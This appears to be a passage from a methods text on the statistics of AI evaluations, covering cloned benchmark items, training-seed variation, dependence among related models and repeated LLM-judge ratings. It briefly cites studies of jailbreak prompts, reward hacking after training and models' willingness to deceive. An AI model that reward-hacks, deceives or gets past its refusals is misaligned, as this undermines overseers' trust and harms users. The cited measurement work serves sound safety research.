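Sometimes a single template covers the whole task being evaluated. If a bank wants a model to calculate one kind of overdraft fee, clones with different balances and dates are a sample of the cases the model will handle. A hundred clones then count as a hundred replicates, provided the balances and dates are drawn in the proportions that customers will produce.

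Clones can also show how a particular change affects a model's scores. The evaluator changes one feature, such as the names in a problem, keeps the rest the same and compares the scores. If the claim is only about these templates, the evaluator can treat them as fixed and count each template's clones as replicates. A broader claim, such as that changing names rarely matters in mathematics problems, requires many templates, each contributing one average difference in score.

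Some clones test whether a model reads the question or just recognises its template. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in their rules, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original action no longer followed from the readings, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. Ordinary clones would not have revealed this, because a model can answer them correctly without checking the readings if it has learned which action goes with which rule.

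A third use of clones is to check whether a model has memorised public questions. A clone with new numbers has a new answer, so a model that relied on memory should do worse on it. Each original question counts as one test of this, however many clones it has. The comparison is fair only if the clones are as easy as the originals.

### GSM-Symbolic: 100 templates with 50 variants each

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known check of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template that specified which names and numbers could vary and what conditions would keep the answer sensible, such as being a whole number. They generated 50 variants from each template, reviewed ten of them by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

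This gave 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 tests with one variant of each template. The 25 models evaluated had scores that varied a lot from test to test. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the distribution of the 50 scores on the variants.

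Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also found that changing the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names. From these and other experiments, including ones with longer problems and irrelevant details, they hypothesised that current language models could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

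The gaps of 12 and 15 points are about what we should expect from 50 tests. In a later rerun of the benchmark, a typical model's scores on the 50 tests had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest and lowest of 50 random draws are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 13 or 14 points is normal. The variation shows that models solve some variants of a problem and fail others. But the size of the gap also depends on the number of tests and the number of questions in each, so it's a poor measure of how fragile a model is.

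### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did that rerun in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the original 25 models, all with public weights and 2 to 27 billion parameters, and checked whether each model's drop was statistically significant.

For each model, they fitted a mixed model with a separate difficulty for every template. If p is the chance of a correct answer to a question made from template t,

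log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βV + uₜ,

where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, uₜ says how much easier template t is than average, and β is the effect of being a variant. To measure the uncertainty in β, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole templates, keeping each original with its variants, and refitted the model 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which β fell on the less common side of zero.

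Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Phi-2 had by far the largest, from 60% on the originals to 40% on the variants. Only Phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models. Długosz and colleagues concluded that the drop was much less widespread than the 2024 paper implied, and that the paper's conclusion about reasoning might be premature.

But a drop that isn't significant may still be real. In the re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. With 100 templates, the standard error of a typical model's drop was about 3 points. If every model had a true drop of 5 points, the test would detect it only about 38% of the time, or in seven or eight of the 20 models on average. So 100 templates are too few to establish a 5-point drop for a single model, and the results are consistent with most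 of the models having one.

Every model answered the same 100 original questions, so the 19 drops are not independent confirmations. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants even if none had memorised anything.

Długosz and colleagues found some evidence of this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but the variants contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues added number size to their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop remained, but it disappeared when the model wrote a short Python program for each problem and a computer ran it. Phi-2 then scored 63% on the originals and 67% on the variants, which suggests that its main difficulty was calculation.

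Larger numbers don't clearly explain the drop in every case where it lost significance. For Phi-3.5-mini, controlling for number size moved the estimated odds ratio from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop, so larger numbers probably explain much of it. For Gemma-2B, the ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the estimated drop was almost as large as before, but the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08, crossing the significance threshold.

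Number size didn't explain the drops for two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, and these drops lost significance when the worked examples in the prompt were reworded. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for them except patterns learned from training data. Some memorisation is therefore plausible, but the results do not support a single account of how all these models solve problems. Neither paper is good evidence about current models, which are well ahead of all of these.

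### What the 5,000 variants were worth

Counting the variants as independent would badly overstate how precisely they measure a model's ability. Gemma-2-9B got 61% of them right, which gives a naive standard error of 0.7 points. The standard deviation of its 50 test scores was 3.4 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.5 between variants of the same template. The effective sample size is then about 190, and the standard error of the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems like these is 3.6 points. The larger Gemma-2-27B was even more consistent. On 56 of the 100 templates, it got the original and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong.

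For example, in one template about hiring a car, the first paid hour has a stated price and each later hour is "twice the cost". This could mean twice the price of the first hour or of the hour before. Długosz and colleagues reproduce an answer in which Phi-2 took the second reading and kept doubling the price past a fortieth hour. A model that always misreads the phrase will fail most variants of the problem, whatever the prices.

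The variants add little to the comparison with the original questions either, because each template has only one original. With one variant per template, the standard error of a typical drop would be about 4.2 points. Fifty variants reduce it to about 3.0, and more would barely change it. Halving that would take about 400 templates. GSM8K's test set has enough questions for this (1,319), but the researchers would have had to write and check several hundred more templates by hand.

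### Item families

Psychometricians, who study tests for people, have dealt with clones for much longer. Large exams need a steady supply of new questions because old ones leak, and writing each from scratch is expensive. Examiners can instead generate many questions from one template. These questions are called siblings, and they form an item family. The examiners then need to know whether some siblings make the exam easier than others.

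Models of item families answer this by giving difficulty two levels. In a simple version, a person of ability θ answers sibling i of family j correctly with probability

1/(1 + exp[−(θ − bᵢⱼ)]), where bᵢⱼ = βⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here βⱼ is the average difficulty of the family, and eᵢⱼ is how much harder or easier this sibling is than that average. The model treats both as random draws, with one variance between families and another within them. As with ρ, a second sibling adds less information when a larger share of the variance lies between families.

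Once the examiners have estimated these variances, they can use a new sibling without trying it out first, by assigning it the family's average difficulty and allowing for the extra uncertainty. An AI evaluator who replaces leaked questions with new clones needs the same information, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the clones instead of the model. GSM-Symbolic's variants, for example, may be systematically harder than the original items because they contain larger numbers.

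Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model with a family level but no sibling level. The templates varied so much in difficulty that, for Gemma-2-9B, one that was a standard deviation easier than average had about 24 times the odds of a correct answer. Apart from the difference between originals and variants, differences between siblings count as chance in this model. Separating them from chance would require several runs of each variant at a temperature above zero.

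Testing organisations don't always model families of related items. *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT* (2026) describes software for estimating the difficulty of automatically generated test items. The software predicts a new item's difficulty mostly from the item's features, so the item can be scored before many people have answered it. It has no nested structure in which related items draw their difficulty from a common distribution, which the paper lists as a limitation.

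### Finding clusters from the wording

Evaluators know which items are clones if they made the clones themselves, but many benchmarks don't record where their items came from. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, look for clusters in the text by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

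They first used the Hopkins statistic to check whether the embeddings cluster. The statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tightly clustered ones. All fifteen sets of prompts they examined scored above 0.6, and the world history questions in MMLU scored highest, at 0.90. But the statistic is computed only from the prompts' text. Questions about one subject share vocabulary, and that doesn't establish that a model's scores on them are alike.

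Their Bayesian model uses the scores as well as the similarity between prompts. For each number of clusters in a wide range, an algorithm groups the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain. The model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, and gives more weight to groupings that fit the scores better. The overall result is the average of the cluster success rates, with every cluster counting equally.

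Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. They used two models with 2.8 billion parameters and ran each prompt 25 times. Their method predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than methods that ignore clusters. They estimated that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The held-out prompts came from the same clusters as the others, so the test only covered predictions for familiar kinds of prompts.

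The method relies on items with similar wording having similar results. The reversed rules in DiagnosticIQ are a counterexample, since changing "above" to "below" hardly alters the text but changes the right answer. The method can also miss real clusters. An embedding could put two mathematics problems far apart because one is about trains and the other about apples, even if both need exactly the same steps.

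Giving each cluster equal weight also changes the score. For one of the two models, Mamba-2.8B, the estimated success rate of one type of attack fell from 31% to 26%. Equal weighting makes sense if the claim is about kinds of attack, since a benchmark may contain dozens of versions of one trick, but less sense if the benchmark's proportions match real use.

The interval for that result also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method counts fewer independent samples. It narrowed because the model treats the clusters in the test as a fixed factor. The narrower interval may be right for these kinds of attack, but it is too narrow for a claim about new kinds. An evaluator could still use embeddings to propose groups, then calculate a standard error with those groups as the units.

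### JudgeSense: a case where the source made no difference

Clustering doesn't always matter, even when items clearly share sources. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models used as judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. They gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings each, and repeated each wording to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. The effect of rewording is the drop in agreement beyond that baseline.

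The items came from existing datasets, and many shared a source. The 250 items on whether a passage is relevant to a topic came from only 50 topics, and the 250 on whether a summary is coherent came from 92 documents. Bellibatlu and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling items, then recomputed them by resampling sources. Every interval still excluded zero, and none widened by more than 0.2 percentage points. For relevance, the average loss from rewording was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.6.

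The clusters were small, averaging between two and five items. The measure is also the difference between a judge's results on the same item under two wordings. A difficult topic can make a judge less consistent with both wordings, but much of that effect cancels in the subtraction. The topic matters only if it makes the judge more sensitive to wording. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had measured the judges' accuracy instead, the topics could have mattered more, even with the same items. Grouping the judges by the company that trained them had a larger effect, leaving two of the four tasks without clear evidence of a practically important difference.

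An earlier version of the check by source had a mistake that would have been hard to notice from the results. The script inferred each item's source from its name, so it counted 250 sources for the 250 factual-accuracy items when there were only 125. For that task and one other, the intervals it reported as clustered by source were actually clustered by item. The corrected script takes the correct sources from a dataset field that the earlier version didn't use, and stops with an error if it can't read an item's source.

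## When does a model count as one replicate?

The conclusion in *JudgeSense* was about judges in general, so both the judges and the items were units. This is why grouping the judges by developer mattered. Models are units whenever a claim extends beyond the particular models tested.

A trained model counts as one replicate when the claim is about the method used to train it. A developer who trains model A with a new safety method and model B without it usually wants to claim that the method made the difference. Training involves chance, so repeating it with the same recipe produces a different model. The comparison therefore has only one replicate in each arm (the group of models that get the same treatment). Claims about A and B themselves need no further models. An evaluator can check that A solves 70% of tasks of a certain kind by testing A alone, and that A is better than B by testing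 those two, which is all a customer choosing between them needs to know.

### One model per arm, thousands of items

Let ν be the standard deviation of the true scores of models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. With s models in each arm, the variance of the difference between the two arms' averages is

2ν²/s + e²,

where e is the standard error that comes from the choice of items and from run-to-run noise. More items shrink e, but only more trained models shrink the first term.

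Suppose the safety method has no effect, ν is 2 points, models of both kinds average 60%, and the developer trains one of each. Each model answers its own random sample of items once, and the significance test allows only for the sampling of items. The false positive rate then depends on the number of items:

| Items per model | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 7% | 23% | 64% | 88% |

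This is simple pseudoreplication, as in the beetle example.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, reports an improvement that largely disappeared when training was repeated with new seeds. The team first fine-tuned a model on training sets of four sizes, all with seed 42. The error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and for one increase in size, the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The team then trained with three new seeds at each size, and the four average scores were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a range equivalent to about one test item. The original interval accounted for the choice of test items but not for the training seed.

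Comparisons with one model per arm remain common because training is expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent seeds are uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods at this scale. It cites two recent comparisons that used a single run per method, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Safety research has the same problem. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether extra training on documents about desired behaviour makes a model keep to that behaviour later. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and acknowledge that they had only one seed per condition in most places. Some of their effects are probably too large for the seed to explain. In one experiment, the rate at which a model chose the option its documents favoured fell from 90%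 to 13% when 2% of its later fine-tuning examples supported the opposite choice. The same sensitivity appeared in separate training runs that used other models or other amounts of training. The seed could more easily explain a smaller effect, in which the documents raised a 27-billion-parameter model's compliance with rules missing from the fine-tuning examples from 26% to 37%. If ν were 4 points, two models trained identically would differ by at least 11 points about one time in twenty.

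### What a new training seed changes

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model. Post-training then adapts it, usually by fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Rerunning one stage with a new random seed leaves the earlier stages unchanged.

| New draw | What it changes | What the models still share |
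|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Initial weights and the order of the text | Text collection, architecture and recipe |
| New text for the last tenth of pretraining | The final 10% of the text | Initial weights and the first 90% of training |
| Fine-tuning seed | Order of the examples, and the starting weights of any added layers | Base model |
| Reinforcement learning seed | The responses the model samples while training | Base model and earlier fine-tuning |

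Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how similar models' refusals are when the models diverge at different stages of training. They took small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data mixes, with three seeds per mix. They gave each base model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models, and measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 harmful prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the refusal rates of two models with the same base model had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds, and to 0.779 for models that also had different pretraining data. A second safety-training seed therefore reveals very little about which prompts a model from another pretraining run would refuse.

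They also repeated one pretraining run more than once with its original seed on different hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. Using the same seed therefore does not guarantee the same model, because tiny differences in the arithmetic can build up over a long training run.

The results were different for how often models failed to refuse overall. The data mix accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although these shares are imprecise (the interval for the data mix runs from 12% to 70%). Suppose a researcher wants the average rate for one data mix, and trains b base models with p safety-training seeds each. As a percentage of the total variance, the error variance is

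32/b + 19/(bp).

One base model with four safety-training seeds gives 37%, and two base models with one seed each give 26%, so two final models from different base models are better than four from the same one. Adding more safety-training seeds to one base model cannot bring the figure below 32%.

If a company only wants to know whether a safety method works on the base model it already has, that base model is fixed and new safety-training seeds are the right replicates. To claim that the method works on base models in general, the company needs to test several. Applying both the method and the comparison treatment to each base model largely cancels the differences between base models, but the method may still help some more than others.

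### How much pretraining runs differ

Chang and colleagues had only three pretraining runs for each data mix. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, but had ten seeds for each of five sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers whose training had become unstable. Even models with similar accuracy gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds on these questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier work had released 25 versions of BERT, an older language model, in 2022. Ten models with 7 billion parameters followed in 2024, but their checkpoints were not public.

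A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The *PolyPythias* project released about 7,000 new checkpoints from 45 new training runs. They are useful for studying how a model develops, but successive checkpoints from the same run share a starting point and most of their training, so treating them as replicates of a training recipe is temporal pseudoreplication. The project has ten replicates for a claim about one model size.

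In larger models, the variation between seeds differs by study and by test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without a first phase on artificial strings of brackets, using three seeds for each. Without that phase, the models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across several tasks. Adding it raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one seed would have given nearly the same estimate. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either a loss or a gain. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when they differed only in initial weights, not data order.

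A check that needs less compute is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different text. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.1 points. This shows that the choice of text for the last tenth of training made little difference to the average, but all three models shared the same initial weights and the first 90% of training, so the figure is not an estimate of ν.

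A standard deviation can also be a poor description of how runs differ. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 80 different seeds and retrained it on text that included some multiple-choice questions. At one mixture of the data, the models fell into two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% because they had not learned the required answer format, and models in the other scored 25% or more. If half of all runs succeed, two identical recipes tried once each will land in different clusters half the time, and an ineffective method will then appear to have a large effect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture learned the format with every seed, so the problem can disappear at a larger scale. A single run at each size would not show at what size that happens.

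### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training seed can change scores a lot even when every model starts from the same base. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language tasks, and the standard deviation of accuracy was between 3.5 and 4.3 points on the three most variable tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes on a fixed 1,000-item benchmark. The choice of items gave each score a margin of about ±3.4 points, and the variation between training seeds was roughly twice as large.

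A bug can also make measured variation too small. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which covers about 240 training runs, found that one part of the software ignored the seed, so supposedly separate runs were copies of one another. After the fix, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.8 points for most methods at 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.0 for one method at 3 billion, based on only two runs. Li suspects that the same bug affects other studies. Seeds that give exactly the same score are a reason to check the code before reporting a spread of zero.

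Reinforcement learning results depended on the random seed long before the method was used to train language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated control tasks in 2018 and found that changing only the seed could make one algorithm's results look like another's. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed progress on a set of Atari games and found that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed after accounting for variation between runs.

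Some recent results with language models vary much less from run to run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three independent runs to estimate an error margin of about 2 points for the success rate that training would eventually reach.

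Behavioural measures can be less stable than accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accurate answers with one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the first reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the second. Each result was statistically significant against that model's own controls, so a comparison of any two single runs could have looked conclusive. With the six models as the units of analysis, the difference between the rewards is 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, which is little evidence that their effects differ.

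In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one variant of a training method reduced the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points between runs. The method made reward hacking worse in roughly 20% of runs, so a laboratory that ran it once would have had about that chance of wrongly concluding that the method increases reward hacking.

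### How many training runs a comparison needs

If two recipes are equally good and each has one trained model, their true scores will differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × ν, or 2.77ν, only 5% of the time. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses this as the smallest difference worth taking seriously between two single runs. If ν is 2 points, the threshold is about 5.5 points.

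To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, even with unlimited items, a researcher needs about

s = 15.7 (ν/d)²

models in each arm. If ν is 2 points, that means three per arm for a difference of 5 points, 16 for 2 points and 63 for 1 point. If ν is 0.5 points, four per arm are enough to detect 1 point. The formula treats ν as known, so small studies that have to estimate it need somewhat more. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* gets 94 seeds per arm for one of its measures and comments that this means "more than anyone will train". Its own estimate of ν comes from six runs, so the number is rough, but it does rule out learning much from one or two.

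### Twenty models, fewer than twenty points

Some evaluations use many models to support a claim about models in general, such as that more capable models are more willing to deceive. An evaluator might plot capability against deception for 20 models, find a correlation and compute a p-value with n = 20. But several of the models may be versions of one product or derivatives of one base model. Models from different companies often share training data, and some developers train new models on the output of older ones. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that language models are therefore not independent systems, and that this matters more for claims about all models than for claims that some model can do something.

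Biologists faced the same problem when comparing species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined a test of whether brain size rises with body size in eight species. If the eight are really four pairs of close relatives, the data contain little more than four independent points, because each pair inherited most of its brain and body size from a recent ancestor. In a worse case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. The two traits are unrelated within each group, but the groups differ in both, so a regression over all 40 species gives a significant slope. Felsenstein calculated that such data contain closer to three independent points than 40. Sampling at random from the 40 species would not help, since the sample would still come from two groups. Sampling models at random from a public leaderboard has the same weakness if a few base models have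 hundreds of derivatives.

For a rough calculation, suppose the 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and the intraclass correlation within developers is 0.9 for both capability and deception. If neither trait affects the other, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated correlation between them by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where m is the number of models per developer and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two intraclass correlations. The multiplier here is 1 + 3 × 0.81, or about 3.4, so the 20 models are equivalent to about six independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.025 with 20 independent models and about 0.31 with six.

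Felsenstein's solution was to compare sister species, since any difference between them arose after their last common ancestor. The method divides the difference in each trait by its expected standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the time since the split. It then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor and repeats the process down the tree. With n species, this gives n − 1 independent contrasts, which a researcher can test for correlation between traits. The nearest equivalent for language models is to compare models derived from the same base, ask whether the more capable one is also the more deceptive, and check whether this holds across many bases.

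The full method needs a family tree, and developers of closed models rarely publish one. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) built trees for 111 open and 45 closed models from the similarity of their outputs. The trees matched known relationships reasonably well, and the distances between models helped predict benchmark scores. *Spanner* (2026) uses the models' weights to calculate distance, so it works only for open models. Given three related models, it identified the closest pair 91% of the time, compared with 89% for PhyloLM. A tree also simplifies how models are related, because a model can learn from the outputs of several others that are not its ancestors.

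Grouping models by developer is easier but cruder. Linguists face the same choice with related languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that adjusting for language family captures only part of the dependence because it ignores structure within families. Grouping by developer also leaves few clusters, and *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

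Felsenstein allowed that ancestry does not matter in one case, when a trait responds almost immediately to the current environment and keeps nothing of its inherited value. The equivalent for models would be a behaviour that the last stage of training determines regardless of the base model. This may be true of some simple behaviours, such as answer format, but Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run still clearly affected refusals after identical safety training.

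### Correlated errors between models

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture and, after controlling for these factors, between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

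Errors from different models can be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. When different models each answered the same question once, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By the design effect formula, 30 such answers are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.7 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so grouping by family would not have accounted for the correlation.

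The effective sample size of 1.65 applies to averaging several models' answers to one question, and a study of 30 models may have a different one for other purposes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that repeated answers from one model were independent once the question was fixed. The answers have the question in common, and it may be misleading, draw on a widespread false belief, or have a wrong answer in the key. In an average score over many models and questions, this shared error is part of the variance between questions, so adding questions reduces it but adding models does not. For a correlation between two traits across models, the effective sample size depends on how similar related models are in their overall scores, which these studies do not measure.

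### When nobody can afford to retrain

A developer with one treated model and one untreated model can still usefully describe them as a single case, report the difference between them with an interval for new items, and state that the interval leaves out training variation. The data can support the claim that the model trained with the method refused more often than the one trained without it. To claim that the method increases refusals, the developer needs either more models or an argument that seeds could not plausibly produce so large a difference. Evidence on ν from similar training at a similar scale can supply that argument, but ν may be much smaller for accuracy than for a safety measure.

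If the developer can train several untreated models, it can follow Oksanen's suggestion and replicate only the controls. With five controls whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the treated model's score has to differ from their average by about 6.1 points to be significant at the 5% level. This assumes that treated models would vary as much as untreated ones.

A laboratory may also be able to train twenty small models for much less than the cost of one large one. These runs can show that an effect exists at that size, how much it varies between seeds, and whether some runs fail altogether, but not that the effect, or even its direction, will be the same in a large model. Adding seeds at the small size can therefore make researchers more confident in a wrong prediction. Li applied five post-training methods at two model sizes and tested the models on school mathematics problems.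 At 1.5 billion parameters, a method called SimPO came last with 39%, almost 16 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. At 7 billion, it came first with 86%, and ordinary fine-tuning came last with 76%.

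## Are results independent when they share a judge or a test setup?

Separately trained models and separately written items can still give dependent results if the evaluator measures them with the same equipment. Hurlbert described a laboratory example in which four treated and four untreated fish tanks are well mixed along a bench, but the treated tanks all share one water circulation system and the untreated tanks share another. If one pump fails or something contaminates its water, all four of its tanks are affected, and the damage looks like an effect of the treatment. Putting forty tanks on each pump would only make the false result more statistically significant.

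He gave two remedies. The researcher can give each tank its own system, so a failure affects only one tank, or connect all the tanks to one system, so a failure affects treated and untreated tanks alike.

In a model evaluation, many things can play the part of the pump:

| Shared part | How it could produce a false difference between models |
|---|---|
| Judge | It favours long answers, and one model writes longer ones |
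| Harness | It rejects the way one model calls tools |
| Provider | It cuts off one model's answers early |
| Machines | Too little memory makes one model's correct programs crash |
| Time limit | It stops a slow model before it finishes |
| Date | The provider fixes a bug in a new model's software a week after the test |

Suppose all the scores from one testing session shift up or down together, with a standard deviation of 2 points between sessions. If an evaluator tests model A in one session and model B in another, the session shifts alone give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Like the effect of a shared wording, this shift does not show up in the spread of scores between items, and adding items does not reduce it.

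### Ten ratings from one judge

Language models used as judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same response, so evaluators often run the judge several times and take the average or majority verdict. This reduces noise, but it does not replace a panel of independent raters, because a judge that treats two equal algebraic expressions as different will probably reject the correct answer every time.

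In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Zhang and Martinez measured how much repeated ratings add. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each rated the same 150 items from VerifyBench ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. Each item has a question, a response and a human label for whether the response is correct.

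To estimate the correlation, they calculated the share of acceptances among the ten ratings of each correct response. If the ratings were independent and the judge accepted correct responses at a constant rate p, these shares would have a variance of p(1 − p)/10. The design effect is the observed variance divided by this figure. They repeated the calculation separately for incorrect responses, so that the judge's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect responses would not count as correlation.

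The judge Qwen3-8B had a design effect of 7.4, so its ten ratings were equivalent to 10/7.4, or 1.35, independent ratings. The intraclass correlation was (7.4 − 1)/9, or 0.71, so even unlimited ratings would be equivalent to only 1/0.71, or 1.41, independent ones. Across all the judges and prompts, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

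The correlation also distorts estimates of how often a judge is wrong. Without labelled items, researchers can try to infer three quantities from the ratings alone: the share θ of responses that are correct, the chance ε₀ that the judge accepts an incorrect response, and the chance ε₁ that it rejects a correct one. The usual method assumes that ratings of an item are independent once its true label is fixed, so the number of acceptances follows one binomial distribution for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. But a consistent judge that rates each item ten times will mostly accept it either every time or never. Under the binomial assumption, only a judge that hardly ever errs could produce this pattern.

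Zhang and Martinez tested this method in 42 settings, half of them with a harder set of items. The method underestimated the total error rate (ε₀ + ε₁) in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% interval for ε₀ never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

Their alternative gives each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is ε₀ for incorrect responses and 1 − ε₁ for correct ones. The number of acceptances k out of N ratings then follows

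k ~ (1 − θ) BetaBin(N, ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s) + θ BetaBin(N, (1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s),

where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item. This adds one parameter to the binomial method, and estimating it takes at least five ratings per item. On VerifyBench, the new 95% intervals for ε₀ contained the human value in 19 of 21 settings. They were also about twelve times wider.

The method cannot recover information missing from the ratings. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, ten ratings per item and a true total error rate of 25%, it still underestimated that rate by about 19 points. Human labels help more. In the settings where a judge accepted correct responses more often than incorrect ones, labelling a tenth of the items cut the average error in θ from 12 points to 3. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct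 responses matched the whole sample.

### The ceiling that more items cannot raise

A judge may score one model's style too highly on every item, and this error would not average out over a large benchmark as unrelated mistakes would. Using the same judge for every model, which corresponds to Hurlbert's remedy of connecting every tank to one system, works when the judge is too harsh on all the models but not when it favours one of them.

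Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this does to rankings. The study ranks "systems", each of which is a model with a particular prompt configuration. When every system answers the same items and faces the same judges, the difficulty of the items and the harshness of the judges cancel out of the comparison. The error variance that remains in a system's average score is

σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ),

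where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. The term σ²ₛᵢ is there because some systems do better on some items, σ²ₛⱼ because some judges favour some systems, and σ²ₛᵢⱼ because a judge may favour a system on particular items. Noise between repeats contributes σ²ₑ.

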